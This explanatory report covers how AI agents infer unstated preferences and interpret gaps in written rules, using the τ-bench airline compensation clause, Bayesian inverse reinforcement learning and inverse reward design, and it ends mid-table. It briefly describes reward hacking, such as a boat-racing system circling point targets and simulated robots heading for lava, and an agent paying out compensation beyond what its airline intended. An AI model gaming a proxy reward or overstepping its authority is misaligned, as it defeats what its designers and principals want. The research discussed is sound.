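# How AI agents infer unstated preferences and follow changing rules, and who answers for the changes they make

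## What is missing from the instructions an AI agent is given?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents today consist of a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text) and tools for tasks such as looking up records, sending messages, booking flights or issuing refunds. The principal instructs the agent in ordinary language, with anything from a one-line request to a rulebook of many pages. These instructions always leave out some of what the principal wants. They also contain rules that are badly worded or have changed since they were written down.

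### Policies, preferences and rewards

People who write about agents use the word "policy" for two things. To a company or a government, a policy is a document, such as a returns policy or a travel policy. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, a policy is the mapping from situations to actions that the program follows. This report calls the first a written policy and the second a behaviour policy. A written policy leaves out many situations, but a behaviour policy covers all of them, because an agent always does something, even if that is to wait.

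Agents given the same document can interpret it differently. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built customer-service cases around Amazon's returns policy, which accepts items "in unused condition" but does not define "unused", and gave the cases to four language models. The models disagreed with each other on identical cases, and repeated runs of the same model agreed more often than runs of different models.

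An unstated preference is something the principal wants that the instructions omit; technical papers often call it a latent preference. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may well buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come to mind. Sometimes the principal has not yet formed a preference. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps to organise a university seminar series. In their example, an invited professor asks whether she may speak over Zoom. The organiser's list of policies doesn't cover remote talks, and he decides only when the agent asks him. Long and colleagues think people often find out what they want by watching the system act.

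An instruction can leave out information an agent needs even when its wording is clear. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which depends on a request together with its context. For example, "Cancel my booking" is specific enough if the customer has one booking, but if the customer has two, it doesn't specify which one to cancel.

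Engineers face the same difficulty when they write reward functions. A reward function assigns a score to every combination of situation and action, and a reinforcement-learning system learns to collect as high a score as it can. The function a designer writes, called the proxy reward, may differ from the one the designer means. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A rulebook for a language-model agent is not a reward function, but it tends to fail in the same way, because it is right in the situations its writers had in mind and unreliable elsewhere.

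### An airline's compensation rule

τ-bench is a popular test in which a language model plays a customer-service agent, a second program plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to obey. One of its settings is a fictional airline, and one clause of the airline's policy concerns delays. If a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the reservation, the agent can offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". A separate clause limits compensation to silver and gold members, people with travel insurance and people flying business.

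Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolicyBank* that the wording makes the certificate depend on changing or cancelling the booking, which the airline did not intend. On their reading, any eligible customer with a confirmed delay should get the certificate, because a delay is just as inconvenient to a passenger who keeps the booking. In one of the test's tasks, a gold member with insurance, travelling alone, complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel anything. An agent that follows the text apologises but does not offer the $50 certificate.

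Choi and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let s stand for a situation (the customer's record, the flight data, the conversation so far) and a for an action the agent could take, such as issuing a certificate. A policy in their formal sense is a function that returns "permit" or "deny" for each pair (s, a). Write W for the function that comes from the written rules and R for the one that represents what the organisation truly requires. The specification gap, which they call a policy gap, is the set of pairs on which the two disagree:

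Gap(W, R) = {(s, a) : W(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)}

In the gold member's case, s is a confirmed delay where the member doesn't want to change the booking, and a is the $50 certificate. W returns deny and R returns permit, so the pair (s, a) belongs to the set. If the set is empty, following the written rules guarantees correct behaviour.

The definition is also too weak for this example, because "permit" and "deny" cannot express that the airline owes somebody something. An agent that never issues the certificate fails by omission, but it has done nothing that R denies. Choi and colleagues also require a successful agent to fulfil the customer's request, but this doesn't cover the certificate, because the simulated customer in this task is instructed not to ask for compensation. A fuller definition would need a third value, such as "require".

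An agent can go wrong with such a rule in two ways. It can misapply the text, for example by sending a certificate to a customer with no membership, no insurance and an economy seat. Choi and colleagues call this an execution failure, and a more capable model should make fewer of them. An agent can also apply the text perfectly and still leave the gold member with nothing, which they call an alignment failure. Greater skill doesn't help here, because an agent that reads the rule more carefully will withhold the certificate more reliably. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on two tasks that depend on this clause. The models matched the answer key in one of twelve runs on one task and in none on the other.

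Cao doesn't accept that the rule is simply wrong, though. The word "after" can state a condition or describe the usual order of events, and if it only describes the usual order, an agent may compensate someone who keeps the booking. On this view, the text is ambiguous and the answer key marks one defensible reading as an error. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page for a cleaned set of 26 of the 50 airline tasks, reflects another view, since its reasons for removing tasks include answer keys that issue certificates without the required preconditions. So the fault may lie in the rule, in the key, or in the assumption that the text has one correct reading. None of the documents contains R, so they can't settle which. Choi and colleagues take the answer key as evidence of what the airline requires, which is reasonable for a fictional airline. For a real one, somebody with authority over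 the rule would have to say what it requires.

### Three kinds of gap

To find gaps, Choi and colleagues collected tasks that four frontier models consistently failed and compared the policy text with the answer key. They sorted the gaps into three kinds.

The compensation rule contains a false dependency, meaning that the text makes one thing conditional on another when the two are independent. The airline's insurance clause has ambiguous scope. It gives a full refund to an insured customer who cancels for health or weather reasons. Agents treat those two reasons as the complete list, but Choi and colleagues treat them as examples, so a work conflict or a lost job would also count. A rule has a missing exception when it prohibits something for good reason in general but omits a case that should be exempt. In the retail half of the benchmark, the shop lets customers exchange a delivered item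 only for a different option of the same product, such as another size or colour. A customer whose office chair arrives in pieces wants the same chair again, but the literal rule forbids that exchange.

These labels are open to dispute. Cao, auditing the same airline rulebook, treats a case that depends on the insurance clause as a plain conflict, in which no reading of the policy permits the answer key. In all four gaps that Choi and colleagues catalogue, the written rule is too strict, but instructions can also be too permissive. The request for the cheapest flight, for example, permits a layover that the traveller would have forbidden. When an agent can spend money, overly permissive instructions are probably more dangerous than overly strict ones, because a customer who is wrongly refused will complain, while someone who is wrongly paid usually won't.

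### Why nobody can close the gaps in advance

Writing better rules helps up to a point. Cao found 17 ambiguities in the airline and retail policies by reading them clause by clause before looking at any agent's behaviour. Software can also close some gaps. The two ambiguities in the retail policy did no harm because the shop's system rejects further changes once an agent has modified an order, however the agent interprets the policy. The airline's rules are more complicated, and according to its policy, the booking system does not check eligibility for compensation.

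Repairs can open new gaps, however. Under the corrected compensation rule that Choi and colleagues propose, a passenger needs a confirmed delay and either membership or insurance. Business-class passengers, whom the original wording covered, have dropped out. The maintainers of a later release of the benchmark went task by task instead, and Cao points out that they ended up with opposite answers for two tasks that share one clause. (The question in both was whether a passenger on a basic economy fare, who may not change flights, may upgrade the cabin first and then change them.)

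The person writing the prompt also can't simply list every requirement. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models between 1 and 19 requirements at a time for jobs such as advising travellers and describing products. As the list grew, the models got worse at meeting the requirements, with drops of up to 19%.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that the problem is much older than AI. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible state of the world, and economists have long recognised that people can hardly ever write one. The parties can't foresee every contingency, working out and drafting the terms may cost more than it is worth, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a seemingly complete promise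 to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to most of these reasons in the design of reward functions and conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Human contracts mostly work even though they leave a lot out. A thought experiment helps explain why. A robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room finds a vase in its path. Its reward function covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, would walk around it. Her contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her, and she would feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they agree to the contract, so they can leave much of it unstated.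 Law and shared norms fill the gaps, but an AI agent does not automatically have either.

On this account, the worker can predict what her community would condemn in the case at hand. A fixed instruction not to break things could not replace that ability. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, but if the patients hold the vase sacred, it matters again.

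Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about machines that knew nothing except their reward, whereas a language model's training text includes a good deal about things like vases. Yang and colleagues found that in 41.1% of cases models satisfied a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt left it out, and more capable models did so more often. Models therefore supply some implied terms, but unevenly. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather, and the exceptions in a rulebook are mostly conditional. When a developer updated a model, large drops in performance were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones presumably satisfy more unstated requirements.

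An agent that knows how people generally behave still cannot tell from that how this airline interprets its own clause. Cao observes that human staff handle such gaps with institutional context and access to a supervisor, which agents lack. Borkakoty and colleagues similarly list frontline discretion, escalation, audits and precedent as things human organisations have built up over decades, and warn that agents may operate without anything comparable.

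### Whose word settles it

The traveller's dislike of layovers and the airline's intention about delays can look like the same problem to an agent, because in both cases the text doesn't match what its writer wanted. But a different party can correct the mismatch in each case.

The traveller is the authority on which layovers she prefers. If she would rather save the money and sleep in the airport, that settles the question. An agent can learn her preferences from what she does as well as from what she says. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with choices between lotteries, an AI that had people's past choices predicted their later ones slightly better than an AI that had their written instructions, 74% against 71%. The airline, however, sets the compensation rule. Every delayed passenger would like $50, but the agent can't learn from their wishes, however many passengers there are, whether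 the airline means to pay. Where a statute fixes the compensation, the agent has to look to the legislature or a regulator instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related distinction between learning a community's norms and learning preferences, which they call separate research programmes. A preference is one individual's valuation of the alternatives, whereas a norm is a durable pattern in a group.

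Preferences and rules also change differently. A preference can drift without any announcement, as the seminar organiser's do while he watches the agent work, and the agent has to notice. A rule changes when someone with the power to change it does, usually on a particular date, and customers' behaviour may give no sign of it. Passengers who complain the day after the airline amends its clause are just like those who complained the day before, so somebody has to tell the agent about the amendment, or the agent has to check.

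The line between a preference and a rule is not always clear. When the seminar organiser types that Zoom is allowed, he states a preference and makes a rule at once, because he is in charge of both, or believes he is, though his department may disagree. On some questions, nobody has decided yet. Borkakoty and colleagues had two people mark the plausible outcomes for ten of their returns cases, and the two disagreed substantially. The definition of a specification gap presupposes that a required policy exists for every situation. But for a jacket that someone has worn once, indoors, with the tags still on, there may be no policy until someone with the authority to decide does so.

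Anyone who puts an agent to work therefore faces three practical questions. What should the agent infer for itself, and when should it ask instead? Which changes to its rules, or to its reading of them, can the principal leave to it? And if the airline's agent wrongly concludes that the certificate never depended on cancelling and starts paying every delayed gold member, who has to explain the payments and take the consequences?

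## How can an agent infer what a person wants from choices and imperfect instructions?

An agent that has watched a traveller pay extra for direct flights has some evidence that she values time more than money, even if she has never said so. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to work out how strong that evidence is. It looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1964 paper on control systems and credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with bringing it into AI in 2000.

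### From choices to a reward function

The agent begins with a list of candidate reward functions, each a guess about what the traveller cares about. It gives each candidate a prior probability, which is how plausible the guess looks before she has chosen anything. It also needs a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each option if a given candidate were true. When she makes a choice, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability of her choice under that candidate, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. These posterior probabilities become the priors for her next choice.

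A model in which people always pick the best option is too brittle. A single misclick would give the true reward function a probability of zero, and no later choice could bring it back. Most researchers use the Boltzmann model instead, in which better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible. If C is the set of options, c the one the person picks and r a candidate reward function, then

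P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β times its reward), and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The rationality coefficient, β (beta), describes how reliably the person picks the option she values most. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more consistently. At β = 2, an option worth one point more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. When the choice is one step in a longer course of action, such as a turn on a drive, the formula replaces the immediate reward with the total reward she can expect from that step onwards, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out.

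Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula without assuming that people compute exponentials when they choose. Suppose the agent knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available option. Many probability distributions fit that fact. The Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy of these, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions about the person. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

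### A traveller who cares about time or price

Suppose a traveller has to choose between an expensive direct flight and a cheap one with a layover. She cares about either time or price, and the agent gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. The direct flight scores 1 if she cares about time and 0 if she cares about price, and the cheap flight's scores are the reverse. Let β be 2.

If she cares about time, she takes the direct flight with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If she cares about price, she takes it with probability 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. She takes the direct flight, so the agent computes

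P(time | direct) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

On her next trip she faces the same choice and takes the direct flight again. The agent now starts from 0.88 and 0.12:

P(time | direct twice) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98

If she had taken the cheap flight the second time, the agent would be back at 0.5. The speed at which it becomes confident depends entirely on β:

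| β | P(time) after one direct flight | P(time) after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

What the agent can infer also depends on which other flights were available. If the cheap flight had sold out, both candidates would have given her choice a probability of 1, and the agent would have learned nothing. An agent that sees her bookings but not her search results can't tell whether she had a cheaper option. The formula also counts near-identical flights as separate options. If the airline adds a second direct flight, five minutes after the first and just as good, her choice of the first raises "time" only to 0.81, although it is hard to see why the extra flight should make her choice less informative. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) acknowledges the model's problem with irrelevant alternatives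 but notes that researchers have used it widely, for instance to explain how people place bets.

### What happens when β is wrong

Researchers often leave β at 1, or another convenient value, without checking how reliable people are at the task. With β = 5 in the example, a single choice makes the agent almost certain of what the traveller wants. If a price-conscious traveller booked the direct flight by mistake, the agent would assign only a 0.7% probability to the traveller being price-conscious.

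Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. After a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the true reward function gives to that choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. But if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations at any β, so setting β too low mostly slows the agent's learning. They therefore advise erring on the low side. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from small simulated worlds. With little data, its method did best when the assumed expert was less rational than the real one.

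Measuring β is better than guessing it, but it is difficult to measure. Choices alone don't reveal it, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that calibration requires a known reward function. Ghosal and colleagues used several. They told people which goal to pursue, watched how well they pursued it and fitted β to the results. They tested this on seven people, who steered through a grid-shaped world with deliberately unreliable controls and also answered easier questions about which of two routes was better. Fitting β improved what the agent learned from the steering and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. Seven people is a small sample, and outside a laboratory it may be hard to get people to pursue a goal that isn't their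 own.

In simulations, fitting β also partly made up for some systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, but it didn't help when people overestimated the chance of a good outcome.

### Demonstrations, corrections and commands

People show an agent what they want in many ways. They demonstrate a task, correct the agent's work halfway through, type commands or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues noticed that the Boltzmann model can cover all of these once one has answered two questions about each. What options did the person choose from? And what would the robot do under each option? The second question arises because a reward function scores behaviour, and a sentence or a shove has no score of its own. They call the link from options to behaviour the grounding, and the whole framework reward-rational choice. For a robot that moves along paths, it works out as follows:

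| What the person does | Options she chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Every path the robot could take | That path |
| Compares two paths | The two paths | That path |
| Pushes the robot mid-movement | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Gives a command | Every command she could have given | Any path that fits the command, all equally likely |
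| Hits the off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | The robot stays put, or carries on |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot does in training with that function |

Under the framework, a robot can learn from being switched off, rather than just stopping. The person could have let it carry on and didn't, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than standing still, and avoid it next time. An edit to an agent's draft itinerary would work like a push. If the traveller moves her departure from 6 a.m. to 9 a.m., she has chosen that edit over all the others, including no edit. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more modest interpretation of corrections, in which the agent concludes only that the new version is better than the old one.

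When an agent interprets a command, the framework lets it consider what else the person could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a robot that considers the alternative commands will rule out that reading, because someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. People interpret one another in much the same way, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning.

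Inferring what a person wants from the options she didn't choose can also mislead an agent. The agent can't see which options she had in mind when she typed a command, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong. The traveller in Ellis and Huang's example asked for the cheapest flight and never thought about layovers. If the agent assumes that she considered "the cheapest flight without a long layover" and decided against it, it will take her silence as a sign that layovers don't bother her. The more alternatives an agent assumes she considered, the more it will read into things she forgot.

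An agent can combine different types of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type, provided the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed. The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who reaches for the off switch when she could have given a gentle push probably thinks things are going badly.

No type of feedback is best in general. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated agent choose between asking for demonstrations and asking for comparisons in eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing. Demonstrations gave the most information at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that which type is more informative at first depends on β. When people make many mistakes, comparisons are more informative from the start, because a comparison leaves only two options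 and the agent can pick two that matter. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six types in ten simulated environments. Judgements about groups of similar situations generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in one environment. The feedback was also simulated, so the results provide little evidence of which type real people find easy to give.

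### Treating an instruction as evidence

The last row of the table, in which a person writes a reward function, comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's account, a designer tries a reward function on the training cases she has in mind and adjusts it until the robot's behaviour looks right. The resulting function is good evidence about what she wants in those cases, but possibly no evidence about what she wants in others. The agent should therefore treat this function, the proxy reward, as an observation about the true reward, made in a particular context.

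To turn this into a formula, let p be the proxy, w a candidate for the true reward function, and V(w, p) the score that w gives to the behaviour that p produces in the training cases. The designer wants this score to be high but is fallible, so the Boltzmann model applies to her choice of proxy:

P(p | w) = exp(β · V(w, p)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β · V(w, p′))

The sum runs over every proxy p′ that she could have written (with a continuous range of proxies it becomes an integral). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

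P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w, p)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the normalising term. Each candidate w has its own Z(w), so leaving it out distorts the result. For example, a candidate that adds ten points to every outcome implies exactly the same behaviour as the original, but its exp(β · V) is exp(10β) times as large, so without Z(w) the agent would find it vastly more probable. Dividing by Z(w), which grows by the same factor, removes this advantage.

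The normalising term also makes the method take a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out how it would behave under every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as a set of β expert demonstrations and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

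The idea also applies to instructions in plain language. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as the proxy and her intent as the true reward. In its account, her intent includes assumptions she never stated and alternatives she rejected without telling anyone.

### The overnight flight

Suppose a designer builds a flight-booking agent and tests it on cases that contain no overnight flights. She settles on "money saved" as the reward, and it works well. After release, the agent must choose between an overnight flight that saves 3 and a day flight that saves 2. Her true penalty for an overnight flight is either 0 or 5, and the agent gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

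An agent that takes the proxy literally books the overnight flight, because 3 is more than 2. An agent that uses inverse reward design first asks how likely the designer was to write "money saved" under each penalty. No training case contains an overnight flight, so the penalty never affects a score. V(w, p) is the same for both candidates, and so is Z(w). The proxy therefore tells the agent nothing about the penalty, and the posterior equals the prior. The expected value of the overnight flight is

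3 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.5

The day flight is worth 2, so the agent books the day flight.

The agent would have drawn a different conclusion from the same proxy if the designer had tested it on this pair of flights, because leaving out a penalty is informative only if she would have noticed its absence. Suppose she could have written either "money saved" or "money saved, minus 5 if overnight", with β = 2 as before. If she doesn't mind overnight flights, "money saved" gives her 3 in training and the alternative gives her 2, so she writes "money saved" with probability 0.88. If the true penalty is 5, "money saved" gives her −2 and the alternative gives her 2, so she writes "money saved" with a probability of about 0.0003. After seeing "money saved", the agent would therefore be almost certain that she doesn't mind and would book the overnight flight.

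When the training cases are uninformative, the decision depends on the prior. If q is the prior probability that the penalty is 5, the overnight flight has an expected value of 3 − 5q, which is more than the day flight's 2 whenever q is below 0.2. Given the same evidence, an agent that starts at q = 0.1 books the overnight flight and an agent that starts at q = 0.5 doesn't. More training data of the same type wouldn't make them agree. The threshold is as low as 0.2 because an unwanted overnight flight leaves the traveller 4 worse off, whereas an unnecessary day flight leaves her only 1 worse off.

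The prior also limits what the agent can be uncertain about. If every candidate on its list has a penalty of zero, the agent can't consider any other value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise say that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward function or something close to it. A large language model's general knowledge of what travellers dislike might supply a sensible prior.

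It is much less clear where the prior should come from when the instruction is an organisation's rule. If the people who wrote the airline's compensation clause had in mind only passengers who change or cancel their bookings, an agent can't infer anything from the clause about passengers who keep them. The agent would then decide whether to pay $50 based on its own prior about how generous the airline means to be. With inverse reward design, the agent can at least recognise that it needs to ask the airline.

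### Does it work in experiments?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and its designer never thinks about lava. The test maps are 5% lava. The researchers compared how often robots crossed lava when they maximised the proxy directly and when they used inverse reward design.

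In the two simpler set-ups, the robot had sensors that identified each type of terrain. One set-up tested for side effects. Its lava sensor had never been active in training, so any weight on it would have produced the same training behaviour. The other tested for reward hacking. The robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one set read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robots went for the lava when it was closer than the real target. The inferring robots took into account that the designer's proxy could equally well have relied on either set, and headed for a target on which both agreed.

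In the two harder set-ups, the robots had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The robots that used inference still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers. Every method did considerably worse when the reward depended on a program that first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because there was a fair chance the program would label at least one lava cell as a target.

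These results depended on cautious planning as well as inference. The robots drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. Planning for the average would have ignored the uncertainty. Suppose the traveller is as likely to gain 5 from an overnight flight, because it saves her a hotel room, as to lose 5. The average is zero, so an agent that maximises expected value books the overnight flight, as the literal agent does, while an agent that plans for the worst case books the day flight.

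Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that cautious planning has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as a pool of lava. Their measure counted only lava, so their results don't reflect this drawback. The experiments also used simulated designers who made random errors, whereas real designers probably make systematic ones. The researchers suggest that the agent should use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

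### Asking the designer to choose between proxies

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) took up that suggestion, using another flight-booking agent as its example. The agent's designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, she adjusts the reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, then stops. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and she doesn't notice because the agent never picked one. Ordinary inverse reward design learns from her final proxy reward that the $7 flight is the best, but not how she would rank the other flights.

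The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions. Both ignore layovers, but one would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither function is what she wants, but she prefers the second, so the agent learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. The agent chooses each question to maximise the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the true reward (the expected information gain). A second version asks her to set the weights of a few features, such as price, while the agent fixes the rest.

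Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated designers in a navigation task and a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features per flight. After as few as five questions, small sets of options led to better choices in new situations than the original method did, even when the questions were random. Well-chosen questions improved the results further. Larger sets were more useful for the first question. However, the simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the agent assumed, which no real agent could count on.

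The agent could ask Alice about overnight flights because her training cases included one that lost. If they had included none, no choice between proxies would have revealed the penalty, because all the proxies on offer would have behaved as if it didn't exist.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy reward function. People compare the behaviour the proxy produces with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the proxy only where it gave too much reward.

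### One reward function per situation

Part of the difficulty with proxies is that designers have to make one function work everywhere. Fixing the robot's behaviour in one room breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate proxy for each training environment instead. The agent treats each proxy as an independent observation of the same true reward w and multiplies the probabilities:

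P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(p₁ | w) · … · P(pₙ | w)

Here each P(pᵢ | w) includes its own normalising term and refers only to the environment for which the designer wrote pᵢ.

The researchers tested this with 30 participants who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant tried both writing separate proxies and writing a single shared one, adjusting sliders until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the reward the robot loses in new environments because it doesn't know the true reward function. Some of the improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers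 also applied the same inference to the single shared proxy. That helped, but the separate proxies still did better.

Follow-up studies found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. The reduction in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

These results may not justify asking an airline's managers to rule on individual cases instead of drafting one general clause. The participants could see the correct path and only had to reproduce it. Managers would first have to decide what the right outcome is, and they might disagree.

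Which cases a designer sees also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several reward functions that fit equally well, an instance of the broader result that behaviour does not uniquely determine reward. The paper's algorithm therefore picks a set of environments that expose different parts of the reward function, then decides what to ask in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to much lower regret in new environments than spreading the questions evenly. The algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it is more useful for choosing test cases than for discovering what nobody has thought of.

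## What can behaviour not reveal about a person's preferences?

An agent that infers preferences from choices relies on a model of how people choose, such as the Boltzmann model. The agent can't confirm this model by watching people, because it sees what they do but not the preferences behind it.

### The traveller who always chooses badly

Suppose a traveller always books the direct flight. She may prefer direct flights and be good at getting what she wants, or she may prefer layovers and reliably pick the option she likes least. The second explanation sounds absurd, but both predict the same bookings.

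Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both parts. Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

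(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the reversed pair fits her behaviour just as well as the true one. In the Boltzmann model, β = 2 with one set of scores gives the same predictions as β = −2 with every score reversed. Researchers avoid the problem by considering only positive values of β, but that is an assumption about the traveller and not something they have observed.

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is the process that turns her reward function into actions. One possible planner ignores the reward function and outputs whatever she does, so she could want anything. More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the AI agent knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help in principle either, since her answers are also behaviour, and a person who always acted against her own preferences would give the wrong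 ones.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The reversed pair is barely longer than the true pair, because it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are probably shorter than the true one. For example, the traveller could be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Specifying this pair takes little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic account must also specify each of her biases and its strength. It is only a conjecture that the realistic account is longer, though, and the simplicity results assume a programming language in which operations like negation are short.

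People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", prior beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An agent with the same assumptions could choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Assuming that people rarely try to make themselves miserable would be enough to rule out the reversed traveller.

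Normative assumptions matter more in less obvious cases. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand with a full house. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. These opposite motives produce the same move. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Her friends would wait to see what she does when she knows his cards, but they would rely on normative assumptions to interpret that too.

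An agent has to be given these assumptions, and at the moment they come mostly from the developer, who chooses the model of human choice. A language model has probably also absorbed many of them from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. The traveller can supply some herself, for example by saying she always books flights that are too early and regrets it. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. Shared assumptions are probably good enough for booking flights. Where people disagree about whether a behaviour such as regular gambling is a mistake or a preference, whoever supplies the assumptions largely decides what the agent will conclude.

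### Two reasons to book a tight connection

Even an agent that knows exactly how a person chooses may be unable to tell why. Suppose a traveller can book either a tight connection or a long layover, which is worth 5 to her. At her usual airport she misses 10% of tight connections. The agent considers two reward functions:

| | Makes the connection | Misses it | Average at 10% risk | Average at 50% risk |
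|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hates missing flights | 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| She doesn't mind missing flights | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

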